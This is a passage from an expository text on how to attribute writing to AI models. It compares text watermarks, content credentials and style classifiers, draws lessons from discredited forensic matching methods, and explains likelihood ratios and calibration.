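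A one-round tournament shows why the signal depends on how freely the model can choose its next word. If both candidates are the same word, the match changes nothing and the winner's average g-value is 0.5. If they are different words, at least one has a g-value of 1 three times out of four, so the winner's average is 0.75. The signal therefore grows with the chance that two draws from the model give different words. The table shows the result for four kinds of choice and the text length at which the mean g-value would, on average, be four standard deviations above 0.5.

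| The model's options for the next word | Average g-value | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally probable words | 0.725 | 79 |
| Two equally probable words | 0.625 | 256 |
| One word at 90 percent, another at 10 | 0.545 | 1,975 |
| One word at 99 percent, another at 1 | 0.505 | 163,000 |

Dathathri and colleagues normally use 30 rounds, which collect more evidence per token and shorten these lengths, though each additional round adds less than the one before. The watermark also depends on the model having several plausible next tokens, and more rounds can't change that. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark. Sampling settings can also reduce the choice of tokens. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, while top-k and top-p remove unlikely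 ones altogether.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, measured the effect of length with the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector found 39 percent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56 and 59 percent at 400. On code it performed little better than chance. About a quarter to a third of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so few alternatives. The researchers used the plain average as their score, and Google's package also includes a trained detector that may do better. These rates are far below the 98.4 percent for the green list at the same length, partly because the green list with δ = 2 distorts the model's choices, while Nemecek and colleagues tested the SynthID-Text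 configuration that preserves them.

### What Claude's watermark shows

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. According to the company, someone with the key can use it to answer only one question: "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" They can't use it to confirm that a person wrote a text or to recognise the output of another company's model, which would have a different key or method. A detected mark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

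Anthropic hasn't published the numbers for its own detector, but the green list illustrates the last limitation. Suppose that text from a marked model is 65 percent green, as in the earlier example, and the disputed 600-word essay has 900 tokens. If the model wrote all of it, the expected z is 9. If the student wrote half of it herself, the expected z is 4.5, still above the threshold. But the expected z would also be 4.5 for an essay written entirely by the model if the subject left so little choice of words that only 57.5 percent of the tokens were green. Because the expected score is the same in both cases, it can't support the claim that Claude generated all the wording.

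The watermark depends on who chose the words, regardless of who had the ideas. If a student writes an essay in Arabic and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. An essay she writes entirely in her own words carries no watermark, even if she took the argument from Claude. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. Anthropic also says that code and short and factual passages carry less of the watermark than other text.

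Whether a text carries a watermark also depends on when it was generated and with what settings. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now watermark their text. Six of them (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not mark text reliably if a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. Anthropic added marking to its older models over the autumn, so text they generated earlier may be unmarked. An investigator who finds no mark would need to know which model the student might have used and when, but this is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

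Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, which is open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and some companies that must check marks on their own Claude output. A university could therefore apply to test a student's essay, but students are not among the eligible groups. Nemecek and colleagues object that people can dispute a false attribution only by using the tools of the company that made the attribution.

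Anthropic gives no false positive or false negative rate on either of its pages. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had disclosed how it calibrated a deployed text detector or reported error rates at the scale of the detector's actual use. Their own results come from other models, so Claude's watermark may be stronger or weaker. When a detector finds Claude's mark, the strength of that evidence is unknown without the threshold and error rates, even though the method can achieve very low false positive rates.

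### Whether the mark identifies a version

The published form of SynthID-Text doesn't encode a message, such as a model's name. Its detector only produces a score for how well a text matches a key. A provider could still identify versions by giving each one its own key and testing a disputed text against every key. The threshold would need to be stricter, because each extra key adds another chance of a coincidental match. In *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka gives recognising the output of Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of the watermark's purpose. Anthropic describes attribution only to Claude in general, and doesn't say whether different models have different keys.

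In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for evidence of a watermark without access to the detector. If a watermark is seeded by the preceding tokens, changing those tokens should shift the model's supposedly random choices. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to write out a forty-digit number after a short phrase and then pick one of four fruits, varying only the last digit. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 picked the fruit it chose most often 57 percentage points more frequently after the most favourable digit than after the least favourable. The differences were 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked.

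By November Anthropic listed both of those models as marked, and Desyatirikov repeated the test with the same prompts. Sonnet 5's difference had risen from 12 points to 47. The digits that favoured a given fruit also largely matched Fable 5.1's (correlation 0.86). Two newer marked models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, had similar patterns (correlations 0.78 and 0.89). Separate keys should have produced unrelated patterns, so the match suggests that these four models share keys. If they do, Claude's watermark can't show whether Fable or Sonnet wrote a text.

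The evidence for shared keys is good but incomplete. Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern even after Anthropic listed it as marked. It is one of the six models with unreliable marks at unusual settings, but Desyatirikov used the default settings, so that doesn't explain the result. Fable 5.1 refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so its result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An unmarked Qwen model produced a 59-point difference in a similar test, so a large difference can arise without a watermark. The change in Sonnet 5 is harder to explain without a watermark because it appeared in a model with the same name, on the same prompts and without refusals.

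### Google's and OpenAI's marks

Google has marked text for longer than its competitors. Google DeepMind announced in May 2024 that it was extending SynthID to text and video (*Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*), and Dathathri and colleagues reported that October that it was watermarking responses in the Gemini chatbot. Their trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses compared how often users gave marked and unmarked responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The trial is therefore evidence about quality, not about the detector's errors, although it is sometimes cited as proof that the watermark works at scale.

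Google's developer page describes SynthID as a family of watermarks for images, audio, text and video, and offers the text version as open-source software. Developers can use the software with a new key to watermark another model's text and detect that watermark. Detecting the watermark in Gemini's text requires Google's key, so the software alone isn't enough. Google's released detector can also return "uncertain" for texts with middling scores. Excluding these texts lowers the error rates on the rest, so anyone who quotes those rates should also report how many texts the detector left undecided.

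OpenAI began marking text later and more narrowly. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. According to OpenAI's help page on provenance signals, ChatGPT's text carries a watermark called textGrain only in the EU, but API customers can turn it on anywhere. An essay generated by ChatGPT in Canada would therefore normally have no watermark.

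The textGrain system prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities. Each version favours different words, and together they average out to the original. The key selects a version, and the model then makes a fresh random draw from it. This randomness keeps repeated answers to the same prompt varied, but it weakens the link between the key and the words. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), a statistical analysis of the method, concludes that the randomness makes the watermark harder to detect.

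Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published some detection rates. It wrote 500 English prompts, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages, and tested its detector at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Detection rates ranged from 42.2 percent of watermarked texts in Romanian to 69.0 percent in Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages where the detection rate was below 60 percent. The description of the test omits the length of the texts, so the figures are hard to apply to a particular essay.

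The figures allow a rough likelihood ratio. At the original strength, a positive result in Spanish is 69 times more probable if the text carries OpenAI's watermark than if it doesn't, and in Romanian 42 times. A negative result is much less informative. It occurs for 31 percent of marked Spanish texts and 99 percent of unmarked ones, so it favours the absence of a mark by a factor of only about 3. In Romanian the factor is 1.7. These ratios compare marked text with unmarked text, not a model's writing with a student's, because a student's text may include edited or quoted ChatGPT output.

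OpenAI limits its text detector to research, academic and similar institutions that study how such detection works, which appears to exclude a university that only wants to check one essay. Its tool for images, audio and PDFs is public. OpenAI's images and audio carry a SynthID watermark, which it adopted for images through a partnership with Google. A SynthID watermark therefore no longer shows that Google's software made an image, so an investigator has to establish which company's watermark it is.

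### Content credentials

A content credential records a file's origin explicitly, so reading it doesn't require a statistical test. When software creates an image, it writes a record of facts such as the issuer, the tool and the time. It adds a hash of the image, which serves as a fingerprint, and signs the record with a private key that only the issuer should hold. It then stores the signed record in the file as metadata.

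Anyone can check the record with the issuer's public key. The check establishes that the holder of the private key signed the record, that nobody has altered it since, and that it belongs to this image. A list of trusted issuers connects the key to an organisation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, gives an example of a successful check, which returns the validation state "trusted", the issuer "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model "gpt-image", and a time of creation to the second.

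This is more specific than anything a text watermark offers, and it needs no comparison with other models. But the name "gpt-image" covers several versions, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. The signature proves who made the statement, although readers still have to trust that the issuer's software recorded the facts correctly. A credential also doesn't necessarily mean that the model created the file. Anthropic attaches credentials to files that Claude "made or processed", so a person's own photograph could carry Claude's credential if they had asked Claude to convert it to another format.

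Uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all strip or break signed metadata, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A screenshot, for example, is a new file made by different software, so it doesn't keep the original's metadata. OpenAI therefore puts both signed metadata and a watermark in its images. The watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot.

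The checker may find only one of the two signals in an image. In the developer guide's example, it finds a trusted credential but no SynthID watermark. The valid signature is enough to establish that OpenAI issued the record, even without the watermark. OpenAI says that if the checker finds neither signal, the image may still have come from its tools, because someone may have removed the metadata or degraded the watermark, or an older model may have made the image.

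### Signatures, watermarks and style compared

Style analysis and watermark detection differ most in how they produce false attributions. Style analysis confuses models that write alike, as when Fable 5.2 attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude. A watermark detector that tests for Claude's key should flag Kimi K3's texts no more often than any other unmarked text, however similar the style. The exception would be a model that picked up traces of the watermark in training.

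| Method | Main causes of false attribution | Main causes of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Content credential | A stolen or misused signing key; reading "processed by" as "created by" | A screenshot, conversion or upload that removes the record |
| Watermark | Chance matches, at a rate the threshold sets; repetition; reading "involved" as "wrote" | Short or predictable text; rewriting; a model, region or setting without marking |
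| Style or word probabilities | A similar model, or one missing from the comparison | A new version, genre or language; editing |

The operator of a watermark detector can choose the false positive rate in advance and check it on any large collection of unmarked text. A style classifier's false positive rate can change whenever a new model comes out. Chance signature matches are so improbable that an investigator can ignore them. Realistic failures with signatures come from a compromised key, faulty software or a careless reading of the record.

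A detector's miss rate determines how strong the evidence from a negative result is. A missing content credential is almost no evidence of the origin of an image found on social media, where metadata is often stripped. A missing watermark could be stronger evidence for a long essay in ordinary prose, if the suspected model is known to mark its text under the settings used. Suppose the student in the running example is accused of using Claude Fable 5.2, and the university's check finds no watermark in her 900 tokens. That result is strong evidence in her favour if Anthropic's detector misses 5 percent of such essays written by the model, but it only roughly halves the odds that she used the model if the detector misses half of them. Anthropic has not published this miss rate.

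## How forensic feature matching failed

Courts accepted several kinds of forensic evidence for decades before anyone measured how often examiners were wrong. An examiner compared a trace from a crime scene, such as a hair, a bullet or a voice recording, with a sample from a suspect and reported that the two matched. Attributing a text to a model by its style relies on the same kind of comparison. Later reviews of the forensic methods identified the missing measurements.

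### Hair

In microscopic hair comparison, an examiner views a hair from the crime scene and a hair from the suspect side by side and compares their colour, thickness, pigment and internal structure. If the hairs look alike, the suspect remains a possible source. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other people have similar hair, which nobody knew because there was no national database of hair specimens.

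FBI examiners often claimed much more than this to juries. Some stated or implied that a hair came from one person and no one else, and others gave the match a statistical weight, according to Wisconsin Watch (2017). Examiners also cited the number of hairs they had compared over their careers, as though experience measured accuracy.

DNA testing exposed the problem when it cleared three men whom juries had convicted partly on the testimony of three different FBI hair examiners. The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed old cases with two defence organisations. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) gives the results up to March 2015. Examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 (96 percent) of the 268 trials in which their testimony incriminated the defendant. At least 35 of these cases ended in a death sentence,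 and the reviewers found errors in 33 of them.

The review counted overstatements, so its 96 percent is not a false positive rate. Telling the jury that a hair could only be the defendant's counted as an error even if the hair was his. The FBI researchers Houck and Budowle provided better evidence of wrong matches. They reported in 2002 that DNA testing had contradicted 9 of 80 microscopic associations, or 11 percent. That figure is the share of positive results that were wrong, which is also different from a false positive rate.

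### Bite marks

A forensic dentist compares a photograph of an injury with a cast of the suspect's teeth, often by laying a tracing of the biting edges over the photograph. The method assumes that people's front teeth are unique, that skin records the differences accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks. *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a review of the research for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that the data supported none of these assumptions. NIST finalised the review a year later with minor changes.

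One widely cited argument that people's teeth are unique came from a 1984 study of 397 wax bite impressions. The study calculated that the lower teeth alone could be arranged in about six trillion ways, and concluded that a match of five teeth was enough to identify a biter. It hadn't checked whether the positions of neighbouring teeth are related, which can greatly change the result. Suppose that each of five teeth is in a certain position in one person in ten. One person in 100,000 has all five if the positions are independent, but one in ten does if they always occur together. When other researchers repeated the analysis in 2011 with scans of 344 dental casts, they found similar teeth more often than the original study had. Features of writing can be related in the same way, so an investigator can't simply multiply the frequencies of a model's favourite phrases to work out how rare the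 combination is.

Skin also distorts the marks. In one experiment, researchers pressed dental stamps onto the shoulders of 40 volunteers who held their arms in different positions, and the width of a tooth mark changed by as much as 54 percent. Examiners also disagreed on basic questions. In another study, 39 analysts looked at photographs from 100 cases and judged whether there was enough information to assess the injury, whether it was a human bite, and whether it showed distinct tooth marks. They reached 90 percent agreement across the three questions in only 8 percent of the cases.

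Warnings about bite-mark matching date back to at least 1960, when the British researcher Ron Fearnhead matched models of teeth to bites in food, then found an unrelated model that fitted the marks just as well. Sauerwein and colleagues write that calls for better research since then have been largely ignored, although DNA testing has disproved some identifications. By 2018 the American Board of Forensic Odontology no longer approved of the word "match". Its guidelines let examiners conclude only that a suspect is excluded, that the suspect is not excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive.

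### Bullet lead

Comparative bullet-lead analysis is the closest precedent for model attribution, because the measurements were accurate but didn't fully support the conclusions. The FBI used it when police had no gun to test, or when a bullet was too damaged to show barrel marks. An examiner measured seven elements, including antimony and silver, in the crime-scene bullet and the suspect's cartridges. If the concentrations of all seven were close enough, the examiner called the bullets "analytically indistinguishable" and inferred that they came from the same melt, or batch of molten lead.

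In court, some examiners went beyond claiming that bullets came from the same melt and claimed that they came from the same box of cartridges. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004), a review the FBI commissioned, collects examples. One examiner testified that bullets must have come from the same box or from another that the same company made on the same day. In a Texas case, an examiner put the likelihood that two .22 bullets came from the same batch at about 0.000025 percent, "give or take a zero", and later conceded that the calculation ignored the different types of .22 bullet. Finkelstein and Levin's *Compositional Analysis of Bullet Lead as Forensic Evidence* (2005) cites a trial in which the FBI's expert called a melt's profile "unique" and put the false positive rate at zero.

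The National Research Council found that the FBI used the best available instruments and measured suitable elements. The problem was interpreting a match. A uniform batch of lead could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets, out of about 9 billion bullets produced each year. A single box could contain as many as 14 distinct compositions. Separate batches could also have the same composition, and nobody knew how often this happened. The committee recommended that examiners say only that a match makes it more likely that the bullets came from the same batch, without giving a number.

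The FBI had an estimate of the false positive rate. It selected 1,837 of the roughly 23,000 bullets in its files, choosing ones that had probably come from different melts, and compared every pair. Of the 1,686,366 pairs, 693 matched, or 1 in 2,433. The committee set this figure aside because the selected bullets might have differed from each other more than bullets in real cases do. The committee's own simulations gave rates of 13 to 40 percent, but they assumed that the two bullets had nearly the same composition. Finkelstein, who had served on the committee, and Levin argue that bullets from different melts usually differ by more, so the true rate was probably much lower. They consider the FBI's study strong evidence that matching bullets shared a melt.

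Even a low rate of coincidental matches for single pairs can understate the overall risk. If the suspect's box holds 14 compositions, the examiner has 14 chances of a coincidental match, and the risk rises to as much as 1 in 174.

A match to the melt also leaves open who fired the bullet. Finkelstein and Levin treat this as a separate question with its own likelihood ratio. Let q be the probability that an innocent suspect would own a bullet from the same melt as the crime-scene bullet, and let f be the probability that bullets from different melts match. If a guilty suspect would almost certainly own other bullets from that melt, and bullets from the same melt always match, the likelihood ratio is

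1 / (q + f × (1 − q))

Suppose f is 1 in 2,433. If only one innocent person in 10,000 would own such a bullet, the ratio is about 1,960. If a local shop has sold bullets from one melt to a fifth of the town's gun owners, and the suspect is one of the town's gun owners, the ratio is only 5, even though the chemistry is identical. The committee had asked for data on how manufacturers distributed their ammunition, but the data either didn't exist or were proprietary.

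Critics had documented concerns as early as 1991, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Starting in 2000, two metallurgists, one of whom had worked at the FBI, challenged the testimony in court. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that researchers had found the same composition in batches made at different times. When the National Research Council published its review, the FBI responded by emphasising the accuracy of its instruments, although there was little dispute about that.

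The FBI suspended its bullet lead test and abandoned it in 2005. The FBI (2007) later said it did so mainly because neither scientists nor manufacturers could say definitively how significant a match was. It had examined bullet lead in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and prosecutors had used the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them. Sniffen (2005) reported in *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests* that the bureau notified 300 agencies that had received positive results but said it had not determined that those results were wrong. It would have struggled to determine this because examiners had no way of learning which melt a bullet came from.

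In model attribution, the classifier corresponds to the chemical analysis and the source model to the melt. Fable 5.2's near-perfect score on texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google resembles the FBI's figure of 1 in 2,433, because both may come from sources that are unusually easy to tell apart. When the other eight labs were included, Fable 5.2 falsely attributed many texts to Anthropic. Even a correct attribution doesn't identify who generated the text, just as matching a bullet to a melt doesn't identify who fired it. If an anonymous post came from Claude and the person accused of writing it has a Claude account, the attribution doesn't distinguish that person from the many others who have one.

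### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint comparison has much better scientific support than bite-mark analysis, but fingerprint examiners have also made confident mistakes. After bombs killed more than 190 people on Madrid trains in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched a database of tens of millions of people and got 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner wrongly identified the print as Mayfield's, two colleagues agreed, and the FBI told a court that it was a 100 percent identification.

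In April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert also confirmed the match. Spanish police then identified the print as belonging to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI released Mayfield after two weeks in custody and apologised.

The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and blamed, among other things, the unusual similarity of the two prints and circular reasoning. Once the examiners had found some points in common, they went back to the unclear print from Madrid and found further features that they already knew from Mayfield's. The colleagues who checked the result knew what the first examiner had concluded, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

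Nobody had measured how often such a large search turns up a stranger with a very similar print. If one person in ten million has a print close enough to fool an examiner, a search of 40 million people will find four such people on average. Comparing a disputed text with every known model has the same problem, because one model will always be the closest.

### Camera sensor noise

The pixels in a digital camera differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, which leaves a faint pattern in every picture. To check whether a particular camera took a disputed picture, an analyst estimates the camera's pattern by averaging the noise in many of its pictures, then measures how strongly that pattern correlates with the noise in the disputed picture.

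Researchers tested this method far more thoroughly than anyone had tested hair or bite mark matching. *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) used more than a million pictures from 6,896 cameras. At a threshold that missed about 2.4 percent of true matches, fewer than 1 in 40,000 comparisons produced a false match.

Phones then began to process pictures much more heavily. In *A Leak in PRNU Based Source Identification* (2021), Iuliani, Fontani and Piva tested more than 240,000 pairs of images from 54 recent smartphone models. They found that different phones of the same model could have correlated noise patterns, and that many Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei devices had high rates of false matches. They suspected the new processing software but couldn't tie the problem to particular models, firmware or picture content.

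The 2009 figure may well have been right for cameras at the time. Error rates for style classifiers can go out of date in the same way.

### The reports of 2009 and 2016

The National Academy of Sciences published a broad review, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, in 2009. It concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could consistently link evidence to a specific person or source with a high degree of certainty. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, set out what such a demonstration would require. It distinguished two kinds of validity:

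- **Foundational validity** belongs to the method. Studies must show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that are acceptable for the intended use. If the method relies on human judgement, many examiners must judge samples whose true source only the researchers know.
- **Validity as applied** belongs to the case. The examiner must be able to use the method reliably, must actually have done so, and must not claim more than the measured error rates support.

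PCAST found that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting the first requirement. It also judged that the studies of hair comparison and of matching bullets to guns by their markings were inadequate. Fingerprint comparison met the requirement, but its false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another.

An attribution method can likewise pass the first test and fail the second. There is some evidence that Bisztray and Gruschka's classifier for C programs is foundationally valid for unedited programs by the models they studied, but its measured accuracy doesn't apply to a program that a student has reworked.

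Prosecutors and practitioners objected to the PCAST report. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on what courts should admit. The FBI complained that PCAST had overlooked many published studies, and the National District Attorneys Association made a similar complaint. In a longer reply in 2021, the Justice Department rejected the idea that only studies of one design could validate a method or establish its error rate.

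These objections have some merit. A method without a known error rate can still provide evidence, and the National Research Council accepted that a bullet-lead match made it more likely that the bullets came from the same melt. But practitioners also pointed to their long experience, which is a poor substitute for testing if they never find out whether they were right. Finkelstein and Levin make this point about the FBI's bullet-lead examiners. Not all practitioners resisted. At a 2019 workshop that included forensic dentists, participants concluded that a bite in skin doesn't record enough detail to identify an individual.

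### Which errors can recur in model attribution

Tamim and Khan (2026) warn in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* that AI watermarks may follow the same path as the disciplines criticised in 2009. The risk is at least as great for attribution from style, because it has no secret key to separate one source from another.

The most basic error was to treat similarity as identity, and a classifier that must choose a name from a list makes this error by design. Tamim and Khan point out that a detected watermark could also have been forged or inherited through distillation. The problem is worse for models than for people in one respect, because developers train models on one another's outputs, which can make the models more alike in a way that people's teeth don't become. Identical copies of an open-weight model can also run on thousands of computers, and analyzing a text's style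 cannot show which copy wrote it.

The lack of data on how common the features are is easier to fix. An investigator can ask fifty models other than Claude for a thousand essays each on the disputed subject and count how many the method attributes to Claude. Hair examiners had no comparable way to sample the population. But generating more essays from the same fifty models would measure the method's error rate on those models more precisely without showing whether a fifty-first model writes like Claude. The investigator also can't sample some models, such as a version its provider has withdrawn or a company's private fine-tune, and can't generate essays by human writers on demand.

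Knowing the expected answer affects software less directly. The investigator's suspicion doesn't change the output of a classifier with a fixed threshold, but it can affect which detector and passage the investigator chooses and when they stop testing. Someone who tries five detectors, each with a 5 percent false positive rate, has a 23 percent chance of at least one false accusation if the detectors' errors are independent. If the detector is a chatbot, naming the suspected model in the question may also bias the answer. This is easier to control than it was in the Mayfield case, because a fingerprint examiner can't forget a colleague's conclusion. The investigator can mix the disputed text with similar texts from known sources, remove all names, and submit each one in a fresh session.

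Claims of zero error can recur in any field where a small test produces no mistakes. In Tamim and Khan's experiments, two of the three watermark detectors flagged none of 237 paraphrased human texts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the false positive rate still extends to 1.6 percent, or up to 160 false accusations if a university checked 10,000 such texts. The third detector flagged 10 of 184.

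## Likelihood ratios and base rates

Hair and bullet-lead examiners could show that two items matched, but not how often items from different sources would match as well. A likelihood ratio (LR) takes both into account. For a claim that model M produced some content, it is

LR = p(E | M) / p(E | relevant population)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence E if model M was the source, divided by the probability of E if the source was another member of the relevant population. E can be a phrase in the text, a detector's output or a score, for example. A ratio above 1 supports M, a ratio below 1 supports the alternative, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

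### Similarity and typicality

Strong resemblance to the named source can still be weak evidence. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, illustrate this with simulated data on the pitch of men's voices. If the suspect was speaking, a pitch of 99 hertz on the disputed recording was 3.12 times as probable as it was if another man was speaking. They then shifted the other men's average pitch by 10 hertz, leaving the suspect's data and the recording unchanged. The ratio rose to 6.68 when the shift made 99 hertz rarer among other men and fell to 1.88 when the shift made it more common.

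The same applies to writing habits. Suppose that 90 percent of M's essays begin their last paragraph with "Ultimately", compared with 85 percent of other models' essays and 5 percent of students' essays. If the disputed essay has this feature, the ratio against another model is 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, which is almost no evidence. The ratio against a student is 18. If the essay lacks the feature, the ratio against a student is 0.10/0.95, so its absence is about 9.5 times as probable if a student wrote the essay as if M did.

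### Choosing the relevant population

Suppose again that Fable 5.2 has answered "Anthropic" for the 600-word essay, and that the accused student admits using AI but denies using Claude. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 gave that answer for 99.3 percent of the texts by Anthropic's models, none of those by OpenAI's or Google's, and 18.5 percent of those by the eight other labs. The likelihood ratio's denominator therefore depends on which other models students use. The table gives the denominator for two invented populations.

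| Models that students use instead of Claude | Probability of the answer "Anthropic" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% OpenAI or Google, 10% the eight other labs | 0.018 | 54 |
| 10% OpenAI or Google, 90% the eight other labs | 0.166 | 6 |

The evidence is nine times stronger in the first row than in the second, even though the essay and the detector's answer are the same. Both figures are approximate because they are based on the assumptions that zero errors in 674 texts means an error rate of zero and that students use the eight labs' models in the same proportions as the test did.

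If the student says that she wrote the essay herself, the relevant population is people, whose writing varies widely. Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that no single distribution describes human prose, since a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. He recounts a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven AI detectors flagged, on average, 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Even a detector that flagged every AI text would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.613, or 1.6, for such writers. Another group, led by Jiang, built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test, and these separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly without disadvantaging non-native speakers. Detectors have changed since 2023, but an error rate measured on one group of writers still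 may not apply to another.

Voice examiners disagree about who should define the population, according to Hughes and Rhodes (2018). One side argues that an examiner shouldn't narrow the population by accent, age or sex unless all parties agree on the speaker's accent or the court can assess such characteristics without an expert. The other side replies that a vague alternative hypothesis makes the comparison unreliable, and that a poorly matched reference sample inflates the ratio. An investigator who compares a second-language student's essay with essays by native speakers risks inflating the ratio in the same way. Morrison and Enzinger advise examiners to tell the court which population they used, so that the court can decide whether it was appropriate.

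Both hypotheses may be false, because a third model may have written the text. Mackor and Prakken (2025) argue that when the hypotheses don't cover every possibility, an expert must make clear that the court cannot calculate the probability of either one from the likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio can also be sound but compare the wrong hypotheses. Voice examiners usually test whether the suspect or another person was speaking, and a good clone of the suspect's voice fits the hypothesis that it was the suspect. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave genuine and cloned recordings to two practising examiners. Two of the four recordings made entirely with ElevenLabs software received ratios that overlapped those of the four genuine recordings, and the examiners did not flag these two as synthetic. They also failed to flag three of the four partly synthetic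 recordings. The ratios measured how well the voice matched the suspect's, and no one had tested the hypothesis that a machine produced it.

### From a score to a ratio

When a method gives a simple answer, such as the name of a lab, the investigator can estimate the ratio by counting. Most methods give a score instead, so the investigator runs the method on essays that M wrote and essays from the relevant population to estimate a score distribution for each. The likelihood ratio for the disputed essay is the height of M's distribution at the essay's score divided by the height of the population's distribution at the same score.

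Suppose that M's essays score 70 on average and the population's score 40, and that both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The natural logarithm of the ratio is then a straight-line function of the score s:

ln LR = 0.3 × s − 16.5

The slope of 0.3 is the difference between the two averages divided by the square of the standard deviation. The constant makes the ratio equal 1 at a score of 55, halfway between the averages.

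| Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 |
| 55 | 1 |
| 60 | 4.5 |
| 70 | 90 |
| 80 | about 1,800 |
| 90 | about 36,000 |

Converting scores in this way is one form of calibration. The usual method is logistic regression, which also fits a straight line but doesn't require the scores to follow bell curves. It chooses the slope and constant that best predict from the scores whether each training essay came from M, giving equal weight to essays that did and essays that didn't. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests a more flexible method that estimates the shape of each distribution freely, but with this method a higher score can sometimes produce a lower ratio.

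Many detectors discard information by reporting only whether a score exceeds a threshold. In the example, 1 percent of the population's essays and 75 percent of M's score above 63.3, so a positive result at that threshold has a likelihood ratio of 75. But an essay that scores exactly 63.3 has a ratio of only 12, while one that scores 80 has a ratio of about 1,800. Reporting only that the result is positive therefore greatly overstates the evidence against a student whose essay barely crosses the threshold.

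The largest ratios in the table are the least reliable. In a sample of 200 essays from the population, the highest score would usually be below 75, so the ratio of 36,000 at a score of 90 depends entirely on the assumption that the bell curve keeps the same shape beyond the data. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that reporting ratios of up to 1,000 takes about 1,000 scores from different-source comparisons. Vergeer reasons that if the ratios are well calibrated, at most one in 1,000 of the population's items can have a ratio above 1,000, so a smaller sample may contain none. With 200 essays, an investigator would do better to report "at least 200" than 36,000. Another option is to shrink every ratio towards 1, and to shrink it more when there is less data.

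Calibration also has to match the conditions of the case. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tests thresholds set for a 5 percent false positive rate on 200-token texts by applying them to shorter texts. At 10 tokens, the false positive rate was 29 percent for the detector Binoculars and 1 percent for a detector using plain log-likelihood. Because the rate can rise or fall, no general correction for short texts will work. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5 percent.

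### The dispute over similarity scores

Some scores measure only how similar two items are. TRACE, for example, looks for the most similar fingerprint without accounting for its typicality (how common or unusual it is). Calibration can turn such a score into a likelihood ratio, but critics object that the ratio will still not reflect typicality.

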